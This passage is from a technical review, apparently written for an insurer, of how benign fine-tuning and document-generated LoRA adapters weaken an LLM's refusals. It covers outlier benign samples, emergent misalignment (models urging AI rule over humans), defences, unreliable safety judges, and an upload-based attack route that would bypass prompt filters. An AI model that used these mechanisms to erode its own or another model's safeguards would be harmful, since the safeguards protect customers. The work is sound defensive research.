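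The starting model's test score is a poor guide to the size of its basin. All four models had rates between 0.19% and 2.5% on 520 harmful requests, but their basins differed in width and depth. Models with a larger average safety margin across the basin tended to be safer after fine-tuning. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the largest margin and Vicuna-7B the smallest. Training on harmful examples moved the models out of the basin, but adding safe examples to the same data kept them inside it.

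Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B. Most of the model's movement in the harmful direction came early in training, when its safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The score fell steeply later, after the movement had slowed. An insurer that tests its model halfway through training could therefore get a reassuring result just before the score drops.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a guarantee from this idea for the average safety of copies of the fine-tuned model with random noise added to their weights. The less fine-tuning moves the weights, the higher the guaranteed minimum. The guarantee doesn't cover the fine-tuned model itself. The width of the basin in a random direction also probably overstates the insurer's margin, because training doesn't move the weights in random directions. Five gradient steps on harmful data made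 half of Llama-2's answers harmful.

### A hundred benign examples that do the damage of harmful ones

Some benign examples affect safety much more than others. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) searched Alpaca and Dolly for outliers, meaning examples that would change the starting model unusually strongly. They measured this by the squared length of each example's gradient. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of its answers from 1 to 5.

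| Training data | Average harmfulness, Alpaca | Average harmfulness, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| The whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 outliers | 3.47 | 3.71 |

The starting model scored 1.18, and fine-tuning it on 100 openly harmful examples raised the score to 3.55. The outliers did about as much damage as the harmful examples, while random examples did almost none.

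In the researchers' first attempt, over 90% of the outliers had very short answers. Training on these outliers weakened the model's refusals but also made it reply in a word or two, so the researchers adjusted the measure to favour longer answers. The weakened refusals fit the shallow-alignment explanation, because a short answer trains only the opening tokens.

The insurer may have many answers of this kind, such as "Yes" or "14 days", which a filter for harmful content wouldn't flag. Wang and colleagues offer a finer check that scores each training example by how much further it would move the weights in the harmful direction than in the safe one. The insurer could use these scores to decide which examples to rewrite or remove, but it would still need to test the finished model.

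### Emergent misalignment

A fine-tuned model can also begin to give harmful answers unprompted. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. They then asked it open questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, and some recommended that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

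Control models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a security class, so the code alone wasn't responsible. A third control, trained to comply with harmful requests, complied with far more of them than the insecure-code model did, but it rarely gave misaligned answers to the open questions. Emergent misalignment is therefore a different effect from losing refusals, and a test made up only of harmful requests could miss it.

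Turner, Soligo and colleagues replicated the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about sport. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned. The effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, and a single rank-1 adapter was enough to produce it. The insurer's data should be nothing like this, but if its approved answers routinely misled customers about their cover, they would resemble the risky financial advice.

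One explanation is that the training strengthens a character the model learned to imitate in pre-training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI found an internal feature linked to morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced the misalignment. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour.

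Turner, Soligo and colleagues suggest in later work that giving bad advice on all subjects is easier to learn than giving it on just one. They could train a model to give bad advice on a single subject, but only by penalising changes in its answers on others. Both explanations can be true, since the general solution may be easy to learn because the character is already there. A third possibility, that fine-tuning only weakens safety training, fits the evidence less well, because the model trained to comply with harmful requests didn't become broadly misaligned.

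### Robustness in image classifiers

The three premises should apply to any inherited property that the new task's loss doesn't measure, not just refusals, and work on image classifiers supports this. A classifier is adversarially robust if small, deliberate changes to an image don't change its answer. Developers usually achieve this by training on altered images, which takes a lot of compute.

In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (2020), Shafahi and colleagues adapted robust classifiers to new sets of images. When they froze the earlier layers and trained only a new final layer, the classifier kept much of its robustness. Training more layers in the ordinary way made it more accurate on the new images but less robust. Adding a penalty for changing the network's internal features preserved much of the robustness. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), which compares seven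 ways of fine-tuning on six image datasets, also reports a consistent trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

### Defences that act during training

The simplest defence is to mix refusals into the training data. In a 2023 study, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and found that adding 250 safety examples reduced the resulting model's harmful-response rate from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 examples gave no further benefit, with a rate of 22.1%.

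The constrained method that Qi and colleagues proposed in 2024 protects the opening tokens. It multiplies the gradient from token t by

w_t = 2σ(β_t [log π₀(y_t) − log π(y_t)])

where π₀ is the starting model, π is the model in training, and a larger β_t means a tighter limit. At the start the two models agree, so the weight is 1. The researchers set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. If training has already made a token ten times as likely as before, its gradient shrinks to about 2% of its usual size at the second token, but only to 89% at the tenth. On dialogue summaries, this lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful-response rate after training from 23.4% to 3.2%, and the task score fell from 51.7 to 50.1. On GSM8K, it cost 4.3 points of accuracy to lower the rate from 3.3% to 2.0%.

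SafeGrad changes the direction of each step. It computes one gradient for the task and another for safety, using 100 safety examples. If they conflict, it removes the part of the task gradient that opposes safety:

g′_task = g_task − (g_task · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe

For example, if the task gradient is (3, −1) and the safety gradient is (0, 1), the corrected task gradient is (3, 0). SafeGrad then adds the safety gradient. Yi and colleagues tested SafeGrad on film-review classification, with 5% to 25% of the training data harmful. The average harmful-response rate was 4.0%, compared with 49.4% for ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy fell from 94.3% to 93.7%.

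This correction may still help the insurer, even though almost no conflict was found on benign data. Alssum and colleagues tested an older method, A-GEM, which makes the same kind of correction without adding the safety gradient. On benign GSM8K data, it lowered the rate from 66.0% to 0.9%. A-GEM corrects only when gradients conflict, so conflicts must have arisen during that training. The average conflict can be near zero even if gradients conflict at individual steps, and the theory of Springer and colleagues predicts that conflicts can also develop later in training.

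Alssum and colleagues took A-GEM from continual learning, the study of how a network can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The method that worked best overall in their tests, Dark Experience Replay (DER), stores some harmful prompts along with the starting model's raw scores for each possible next token. It then penalises any change in those scores:

L = L_task + λ‖f_θ(x) − z‖²

Here x is a stored prompt, z is the starting model's scores and f_θ(x) gives the current model's scores. On benign GSM8K data, DER lowered the harmful-response rate from 66.0% to 0.5%, and accuracy fell from 24.8% to 22.0%. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for safety, lowered the rate only to 44.8%. Preserving the model's outputs worked much better here than preserving its most important weights, which fits the finding that no part of the network is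 used only for safety.

DER also made the model refuse more harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. After training on GSM8K data that was 10% harmful, the model refused 14.4% of these requests, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. The insurer's assistant might refuse to tell a customer how thieves break into cars, even if the customer wants to prevent a break-in. With learning without forgetting, which keeps the model's internal representations of the task data close to the starting model's, the model refused only 3.0%, but the method's protection collapsed when the harmful share of the data rose to 20%.

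Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, vary the strength of the constraint during training. A separate model or a simple classifier estimates the risk s of each batch, from 0 to 1, and the loss is

L = (1 − β)L_task + βL_KL, where β = β_min + (β_max − β_min)s

L_KL penalises divergence from the starting model, so the model learns less from risky batches. After training on 300 harmful examples, five models with 3 to 8 billion weights had harmful-response rates between 1.7% and 9.1%, compared with about 97% after ordinary fine-tuning. With a fixed constraint, the rates were 4.3% to 14.0%, so the adaptive part accounts for only a little of the improvement. Goel and colleagues describe task performance as competitive.

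The insurer's questions about burst pipes would probably get low risk estimates, so the constraint would be loosest for them. Benign examples can weaken refusals without looking risky, so the method may protect the insurer less than its results on harmful data suggest.

### Projection after training

Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues proposed in 2024, corrects the adapter after ordinary fine-tuning. It subtracts the weights of the model before safety training from those of the safety-trained model, and uses the difference to define directions for each layer. If the adapter's change to a layer departs too far from that layer's directions, Safe LoRA replaces the change with its projection onto them. The insurer would need both versions of the model, but no safety examples or further training.

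Alssum and colleagues compared Safe LoRA with DER on Llama-2-7B, using training data that was 10% harmful:

| Task | Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safe LoRA | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Harmful-response rate | 76.7% | 24.4% | 2.3% |
| | Task accuracy | 22.4% | 23.0% | 20.8% |
| Film reviews | Harmful-response rate | 78.3% | 72.4% | 5.9% |
| | Task accuracy | 94.5% | 94.7% | 94.3% |
| Writing code | Harmful-response rate | 86.9% | 35.5% | 1.7% |
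| | Task accuracy | 20.1% | 18.3% | 19.5% |

Safe LoRA reduced accuracy only slightly, but it left far more harmful behaviour than DER and barely helped on film reviews. This may be because it keeps the part of a weight change that lies along the directions of safety training, and Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful training also works well along those directions. They also tried removing that part after training on data that was 20% harmful. Harmfulness fell no faster than when they removed random parts, and mathematics scores fell faster.

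The table's comparison used deliberately contaminated data, so Safe LoRA might do better on the insurer's clean examples. Safe LoRA is also easier to try on an existing adapter, because DER requires the insurer to retrain.

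## How the choice of hyperparameters affects safety

Defences such as DER and SafeGrad add stored prompts or a second gradient to fine-tuning. If poor settings cause most of the damage, the insurer may not need these defences, because a lower learning rate or a larger batch could be enough to preserve the model's refusals. The main evidence for this explanation comes from full fine-tuning, and experiments with LoRA fit it less well.

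### The claim that poor settings are to blame

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that safety problems after benign fine-tuning often come from poor optimisation choices rather than an inherent trade-off. They started from a common recipe for full fine-tuning, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and small batches, then varied the learning rate, batch size, number of passes over the data and gradient accumulation. Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients from several batches before each step, so it acts much like a larger batch.

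After training on Dolly with the default settings, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses to 15.96% of 520 requests. The best settings lowered this rate to 4.62%. They also raised the model's score on MT-Bench, which rates instruction-following on a scale of 1 to 10, from 4.46 to 4.89. On Alpaca, the best settings lowered the harmful-response rate from 18.46% to 8.08%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 4.98 to 4.67.

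Kim and colleagues suggest that large steps and small batches can push a model out of its safety basin. Like Peng and colleagues, they found that random changes to the weights destroyed a model's refusals before its general ability. Joshi and colleagues reduced forgetting with a low learning rate and small batches, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' preference for large ones. Both results are compatible with the view that smaller total changes to the weights are safer, because a larger batch at a fixed learning rate also means fewer steps.

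Kim and colleagues measured the fall from 16% to about 5% by keyword matching. Their software counted an answer as safe if it contained any phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry", "illegal" and "Hello!". An answer that included a warning that forging invoices is illegal, followed by instructions for doing it, would count as safe. One refusal printed in the paper, to a request for help spreading fake news, contains none of the listed phrases, so it would count as harmful. GPT-4o also scored the answers from 1 (safe) to 5, and the average fell from 1.59 to 1.34, so the improvement was probably real.

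Results on other models and on disguised requests were less reassuring. The table gives harmful-response rates after training on Dolly. The last column gives the rates for weight averaging, which Kim and colleagues also propose.

| Model | Requests | Default settings | Best settings | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Direct | 16.0% | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| | Disguised | 57.5% | 48.9% | 37.3% |
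| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Direct | 63.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| | Disguised | 83.1% | 66.7% | 70.6% |
| Phi-3 (3 billion weights) | Direct | 49.0% | 18.3% | 1.5% |
| | Disguised | 80.0% | 65.7% | 49.4% |

Better settings removed most of the harmful answers to direct requests but far fewer of the harmful answers to disguised requests. The paper doesn't give the models' failure rates before fine-tuning, so some of the remaining failures may have already been present. The tuned Llama model also did worse on harmless requests that resembled the disguised ones, scoring 74.8%, compared with 80.5% under the default settings.

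The training data mattered at least as much as the settings. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers after being fine-tuned on 15,000 examples from ORCA, a set of instructions with detailed explanations, and the rate was 0.19% after 50,000 examples. The claim that poor settings cause most of the damage is therefore best supported for one model, two datasets and openly harmful requests.

### Averaging the weights during training

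A search for good settings takes many runs, so Kim and colleagues also propose a method that works at fixed settings. It keeps an exponential moving average of the weights:

θ_EMA,t = η θ_EMA,t−1 + (1 − η) θ_t

Here θ_t is the model's weights after step t, and η sets how much of the previous average to keep (it is not the learning rate in this formula). The average starts at θ₀, the starting model's weights, and is meant to retain some of that model's safety.

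The formula doesn't explain the results. After t steps, the starting weights make up only η^t of the average. With η = 0.25, the value that worked best in one set of tests, that is less than one millionth after ten steps, and a pass over Dolly takes hundreds of steps. The average would therefore be almost identical to the weights from the last few steps. If the software instead resumed training from the average after every step, this would have the same effect as lowering the learning rate by a quarter, which seems too small a change to explain the results. The paper also gives η as 0.1 in its description of the main experiments. The results are promising, but the insurer shouldn't rely on the method until someone has reproduced them and clarified the calculation.

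Merging after training keeps a set share of the starting weights. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) describes the simplest form, a weighted average of the starting and fine-tuned weights, and reports that it reduces the loss of safety while preserving task performance. For a LoRA adapter, this averaging is the same as lowering the adapter strength s. Kim and colleagues also tried merging on fully fine-tuned models. Giving the starting weights a share of one half lowered the harmful-response rate, apparently to below 3%, while instruction-following stayed fairly steady. This suggests the insurer could restore some refusals by lowering an adapter's strength.

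### Early losses and later recovery

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) that safety tests should use the settings a practitioner would choose for the task, because conclusions drawn from settings chosen arbitrarily are arbitrary too. They fine-tuned four models on five benign datasets with LoRA, at ranks 16 and 64, adapting either two attention matrices per layer or all the large matrices. They used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ throughout. They saved a copy of each model after each of five passes over the data and tested every copy on 1,840 harmful requests from four sources.

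Safety generally fell during the first two passes and then recovered, while accuracy on the task kept rising. Four of the datasets have answers that a program can check, so the researchers could pick the most accurate saved version for each model and task. These are the harmful-response rates of those versions, as judged by Llama Guard 3:

| Training task | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
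|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science10k (science with reasoning) | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| ARC (multiple-choice science) | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| BoolQ (true-or-false reading questions) | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

The rate for Llama-3.1-8B, the insurer's model, changed by less than 3 points on every task. This is the most encouraging evidence for an insurer that selects its assistant by accuracy. However, the fifth dataset, Alpaca, which most resembles a claims desk's free-form answers, is missing from the table because it has no standard accuracy score.

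Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovers, and other researchers have not consistently found that it does. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that more passes raised both accuracy and the harmful-response rate, though the increase was mild on mathematics and code. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that extra passes often made little difference when the test requests were in English. It suggests that models that answered fewer harmful requests in other languages after longer training may simply have become less capable. That explanation doesn't fit the Canadian results on mathematics well, because accuracy rose as safety recovered. The insurer should test each saved version and not assume that a longer run will repair the damage.

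### Harmful answers, incoherent answers and unreliable judges

The two highest rates in the table above, 48.7% and 35.8%, are probably misleading. Training on ARC teaches a model to answer with a single letter, and some models then answered harmful requests with a single letter too. One model trained on BoolQ answered a request for help with destroying evidence of a murder with the word "FALSE". Neither kind of answer helps anyone commit a crime, but Llama Guard marked many of the single-letter answers as unsafe. A hyperparameter search that used Llama Guard as its judge could reject a model as dangerous when the actual problem was that the model could no longer write sentences.

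Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a second language model, so a high value can indicate incoherent answers. The insurer has particular reason to check perplexity if many of its approved answers are as short as "14 days".

Safety judges can give conflicting ratings even when a model's answers are coherent. Between the first and fifth passes of training on Alpaca, Llama-3.2-1B became less harmful according to Llama Guard, but complied with more requests according to another judge, which checked only whether the model had fulfilled them. The choice of test requests can also reverse a conclusion. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the starting model on one set of requests and less safe on another.

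Errors like these affect a measured rate in a predictable way:

measured rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Here p is the true harmful-response rate, m is the share of harmful answers that the judge misses, and f is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that a change in answer style alone could raise m by up to 0.24. Suppose p is 10%, f is zero and fine-tuning changes the model's style so that m rises from 0.10 to 0.34. The measured rate falls from 9% to 6.6%, although the true rate is still 10%.

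According to *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), judges can also give different verdicts when they repeat the same task, and superficial features may sway even those that agree closely with humans. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,442 human-verified samples and found them, on average, only slightly better than chance in adversarial tests. Those tests use attacks designed to get past a model's refusals, so judges may do better on the insurer's direct requests.

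An LLM judge's reliability also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were generally poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harm such as violence. A judge might therefore recognise instructions for a weapon but miss advice that misleads a customer about a claim. Claims staff should read a sample of the answers the judge passes as well as those it flags.

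### Whether the best settings for the task are safe

A learning rate that is cautious for full fine-tuning can be very low for LoRA, so published safety results need to be grouped by method before they are compared. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) searched for the best rates on nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights and four sets of customer data. They trained each model on 5,000 examples, the same number the insurer has. The best rate was about 10⁻³ for LoRA and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning, a ratio of about 33, compared with the ratio of about 10 that Thinking Machines found. They chose settings by validation loss and did not measure safety.

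| Study | Method | Learning rate | α/r | Safety result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Mainly full fine-tuning | 2 × 10⁻⁵ by default | None | Better settings reduced harmful answers |
| Fraser and colleagues (below) | LoRA | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Not stated | Substantial loss in every case |
| Zhang and colleagues (below) | LoRA | 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 | Larger loss at the higher rate |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | LoRA | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 | Early loss, often followed by recovery |
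| O'Neill and colleagues | Both | Best near 10⁻³ for LoRA and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning | 0.5 | Not measured |

Kim and colleagues included one LoRA run, in which the model gave harmful responses to 3.7% of direct requests. They give no separate learning rate for it. If they used their default of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the adapter may have been safer partly because it learned less.

However, a low learning rate doesn't always protect a LoRA model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion on Dolly and Alpaca. They used cautious settings for LoRA, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 64, but both models became substantially more harmful on both datasets. The Llama model lost much less safety when it was trained on its own answers to the same questions.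 This fits the earlier finding that training on a model's own answers limits forgetting, and it suggests that the content of the data was the main cause of the lost safety.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) provides similar evidence for full fine-tuning. Training on 100 benign examples raised the harmful-response rate from zero to above 52%, even when the researchers picked examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. They had done the safety training themselves, apparently with as few as 256 examples in one case, so the refusals may have been unusually fragile.

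Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, tested most directly whether settings that improve performance on a task are also safe. They used LoRA to train three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation. Raising the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ generally improved accuracy, but it also made all three models lose more safety on most tasks. A search for the most accurate setting would therefore usually choose the less safe of the two rates. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was the least safe model before fine-tuning, lost a substantial amount of safety even at the lower rate.

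The learning rate alone isn't enough to predict how much safety a model loses. At the higher rate, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful responses 31.0% of the time on average after one pass over GSM8K. The most accurate Llama-3.1-8B in the Canadian study, trained on the same task at the same learning rate, did so 6.9% of the time. Both studies used Llama Guard 3 as the judge, but their models and test requests differed, as did two training settings. Zhang and colleagues stopped after one pass, when the Canadian models were often at their least safe, and their α/r was twice as large, so each adapter had a stronger effect on its layer's output.

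The best LoRA rate for the insurer's task could be 10⁻³, five times the rate that proved harmful in *DataRx*. Neither set of experiments went that high, so the effect on refusals could be worse there, or a longer run might undo some of it. However, validation loss is often nearly flat around its best value. O'Neill and colleagues found that using 10⁻³ everywhere raised the loss by less than 0.01 compared with tuning the rate separately for each case. If several of the insurer's settings are this close, it can choose the safest of them and perform almost as well on claims questions.

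### Adding safety to the search

A search that scores only claims questions can't make that choice, because L_val doesn't measure refusals. If the more harmful of two configurations has a slightly lower L_val, the search selects it.

A constraint changes this. Write R(θ) for the harmful-response rate and r_max for the highest rate the insurer will accept:

find λ such that L_val(θ*(λ)) is low and R(θ*(λ)) ≤ r_max

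Suppose a search produces these four models:

| Configuration | Accuracy on claims questions | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 14% |
| B | 92% | 9% |
| C | 91% | 2% |
| D | 90% | 5% |

A search on accuracy alone selects A. With a limit of 10% it selects B, and with a limit of 3% it selects C. D is never selected, whatever the limit, because C is both more accurate and safer. A, B and C form the Pareto front, the set of models for which no other candidate is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. A search with two objectives returns the whole front, and the insurer can choose from it.

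The weighted score introduced earlier, accuracy − w × harmful-response rate, works less well here. It selects A when w is below about 0.17 and C when w is above that, but never B. An insurer that can state a maximum acceptable harmful-response rate should use that limit as a constraint instead of guessing a weight.

Researchers have used both kinds of search for related purposes. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) uses constrained Bayesian optimisation to choose a learning rate and weight decay near the Pareto front, but its second measure is how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, rather than safety. *Faster, Cheaper, Better* (2025) includes safety among its objectives and finds that safer configurations can cost more and respond more slowly, but it searches over the parts of a retrieval system, such as the language model. Neither paper tests whether such a search preserves a model's refusals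 during fine-tuning.

A safety term can also be added to the training loss. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), which introduced SafeGrad, gives the usual form as L_user + ρL_align, where L_user is the loss on the task and L_align is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests. The weight ρ is another hyperparameter. A safety constraint on the search only filters models after they are trained, while ρ changes the models that training produces, so it can help when every ordinary configuration fails the constraint.

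The amount and source of safety data are settings too, and poorly chosen data can make a model less safe than adding none. Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every 100 task examples. Random examples from the Aegis dataset lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average harmful-response rate from 20.2% to 7.5%, but random examples from BeaverTails raised it to 59.2%, probably because that dataset contains many poor examples. Choosing examples where the model's own answer was furthest from a refusal gave rates of 4.3% with Aegis and 13.7% with BeaverTails. Safer models also tended to refuse more harmless questions, so the insurer should count those refusals in its hyperparameter search as well.

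An average rate can still hide a serious weakness. Suppose the insurer tests the model on 500 harmful requests, 50 of them about fraud, and it answers ten harmfully. The average is 2%, but if all ten concern fraud, the rate for fraud is 20%. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) makes this objection to training methods that control only the average loss on safety data. It proposes a chance constraint, which limits how often safety gets worse across individual examples. In a search, the insurer can get some of the same protection by setting a separate limit for fraud.

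### A lucky winner among 20 configurations

Testing many configurations for safety creates a problem of its own. Suppose the insurer tests 20 configurations on 100 harmful requests each, and every one has a true harmful-response rate of 5%. The chance that a given configuration produces at most one harmful answer is

0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.037

If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

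1 − (1 − 0.037)²⁰ ≈ 0.53

The lowest of the 20 measured failure rates averages about 1.4%, and about 53% of the time it is 1% or less, even though the configuration with that rate is no safer than the others. If the models tend to fail on the same requests, their results aren't independent, and the lowest measured rate understates the true rate by less.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied the same problem in ordinary hyperparameter searches. In about 10% of cases, the search selected a configuration that did worse on new data than the default or the first one tried. The effect is usually mild, but a search that relies on a safety test with few requests and rare failures is especially prone to it.

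The remedy is to test the chosen model on harmful requests that were not used in the search. When *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares ways of choosing between saved versions of a model, it likewise fixes each choice before evaluating it on independent data. In the example, a fresh test would give about 5% on average, regardless of the rate measured during the search.

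The fresh test also needs enough requests. With 100, a model with a true rate of 5% will usually have a measured rate between about 1% and 9%. With 1,000, the range narrows to about 3.6% to 6.4%. Larger tests during the search also help. If the insurer used 1,840 requests per configuration, as the Canadian researchers did for each saved version, the lowest of 20 measured rates would typically be about 4%.

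Testing with more requests doesn't remove the randomness of training. Fraser and colleagues trained the same Llama model on Dolly with the same settings but five different random seeds, which determine choices such as the order of the examples. After four passes through the data, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. The insurer should therefore deploy the exact weights it tested. If it retrains with the selected settings, for example to add new approved answers, it needs to test the new model too. If a model fails the fresh test and the insurer returns to the search, the test requests have influenced the selection, so the next candidate needs a new set.

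## How generated adapters affect safety

An insurer that fine-tunes its model can deploy exactly the weights that passed its safety test. A hypernetwork generates a new adapter for each document, so testing one adapter doesn't show that the next is safe. This matters more if generated adapters make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, but researchers have barely studied whether they do.

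### The missing measurement

A simple experiment would be to put the same harmful requests to a starting model with and without a generated adapter, and compare the harmful-response rates. Nobody appears to have published such a test for adapters generated from documents or task descriptions. The main results for Text-to-LoRA, Doc-to-LoRA, SHINE and CLIK concern accuracy, speed and memory.

In the closest measurement, Pathmanathan and Huang's generated adapters reduced harmful responses. But they generated those adapters from safety policies to make the model safer, so the result is weak evidence about how an adapter generated from a home insurance policy would affect safety.

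The gap is more serious because Charakorn and colleagues suggest moving safety instructions into the weights. They call safety and alignment prompts "prime candidates" because these prompts otherwise take up space in the context window for as long as the model is in use. The insurer could generate an adapter from the sentence "Refuse to help with forged invoices" and delete the sentence from its prompt. Doc-to-LoRA trained its hypernetwork mainly on factual questions about web pages and did not test whether a model refuses as reliably when the instruction is in its weights instead of its prompt.

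### Doc-to-LoRA's interference test

There is better evidence that generated adapters have side effects of some kind. The SQuAD test in which an adapter made from "You are a useful assistant" halved the model's score also had a second condition, in which Charakorn and colleagues replaced each passage with an unrelated book chapter of about 4,000 tokens. These are the scores, from 0 to 1, for three ways of giving each text to the model:

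| Replacement text | In the prompt | Doc-to-LoRA adapter | Ordinary distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a useful assistant." | 0.201 | 0.096 | 0.211 |
| Book chapter | 0.175 | 0.126 | 0.203 |

All the scores are low because the model had to answer from memory. With the chapter, the generated adapter scored 28% lower than the prompt. Ordinary distillation, which used ten generated questions for each text, caused no similar drop, so moving a text into the weights doesn't have to disrupt what the model already knows.

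Charakorn and colleagues' explanation is that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about its document. This is plausible because training never penalised an adapter for worsening answers to other questions. It is still a hypothesis, because they did not test it by training a second hypernetwork on different data.

The test measures the adapter's side effects on knowledge, not on safety. A model that scores lower has recalled fewer facts, but it may still refuse every harmful request. The adapter could make refusals more or less likely. If it makes the model look for every answer in the document, the model might respond to a request for a fake invoice by explaining that the policy doesn't cover the subject. It might also start answering without the opening words on which its refusals depend.

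### Why an irrelevant document still has an effect

When a document is in the prompt, the model's attention layers can give it almost no weight if the question is about something else. An adapter has no equivalent step. Derehag (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis*, writes the output of an adapted layer as

z′ = Wx + Σ_d B_dA_dx + B_0A_0x

where x is the layer's input, each d is a loaded document, and B_0A_0 is a shared term that Doc-to-LoRA adds whatever the documents are. The software computes these corrections for every token of every request. A document's correction disappears only if A_dx happens to be zero or B_d cancels it, and the interference test suggests that the hypernetwork hasn't learned to arrange this for unrelated questions.

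Derehag, who works at a company that builds memory systems for AI agents, examined how adapters interfere with one another. He loaded adapters for several documents, only one of which contained the answer, into Gemma-2-2b-it. In one experiment, all the adapters acted in the first eight layers, and only the relevant one acted after that. The model's F1 score fell from 0.611 with eight documents to 0.111 with 16. Interference in the early layers alone was therefore enough to make the answers much worse.

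A single document can cause errors too. Derehag looked at questions that the model answered correctly with the passage in its prompt but wrongly with the adapter. In 46% of these cases, the wrong answer matched the correct answer to a different question about the same passage. The insurer's assistant might give the deadline for fire claims to a customer who asked about theft, and a test of refusals would miss this error.

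### How an untrusted document could weaken refusals

Suppose customers can upload repair estimates, and the insurer's server generates an adapter from each one so that the assistant can discuss it. An argument for expecting a safety problem has four premises:

1. People outside the company write some of the documents.
2. The hypernetwork converts whatever text it receives into a weight change.
3. The change affects answers to questions that the document doesn't concern.
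4. Some of these changes make the model refuse fewer harmful requests.

The premise about outside authors holds because of the upload feature. Attackers already have a reason to exploit such access in retrieval systems. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes an attack that plants false statements in a document collection so that a model repeats them. The attack targets factual answers rather than refusals and doesn't require retraining the model.

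By design, Doc-to-LoRA can convert any text into a weight change, but it is less clear whether instructions survive the conversion as well as facts do. In another test, Charakorn and colleagues put the passage in the prompt and generated the adapter from the question. The model's answers contained 59% of the reference words, compared with 19% when it had the question but no passage. However, only 4% of the words in its answers with the passage matched the reference, so it may often have repeated much of the passage. Some published examples do answer the question directly, which suggests that at least part of a request can pass through the adapter.

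The interference test supports the premise about unrelated questions, but there is no direct evidence for the premise about refusals. That premise is an extrapolation from fine-tuning, where benign data can weaken refusals, to generated adapters, which are produced by a different process and differ from fine-tuned ones in size and direction.

The harm may also be less than the argument suggests, because Doc-to-LoRA trains the hypernetwork to make the model answer as it would with the document in its prompt. If the hypernetwork did this perfectly, a malicious estimate would be no more dangerous in the weights than in the prompt. The additional risk comes from the hypernetwork's errors, and nobody has measured how those errors affect refusals.

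Even if the two risks are equal, a filter that checks prompts for suspicious instructions would check only the customer's question, because the document is no longer in the prompt. The insurer would have to scan each estimate before generating the adapter, and record which document was loaded for each answer.

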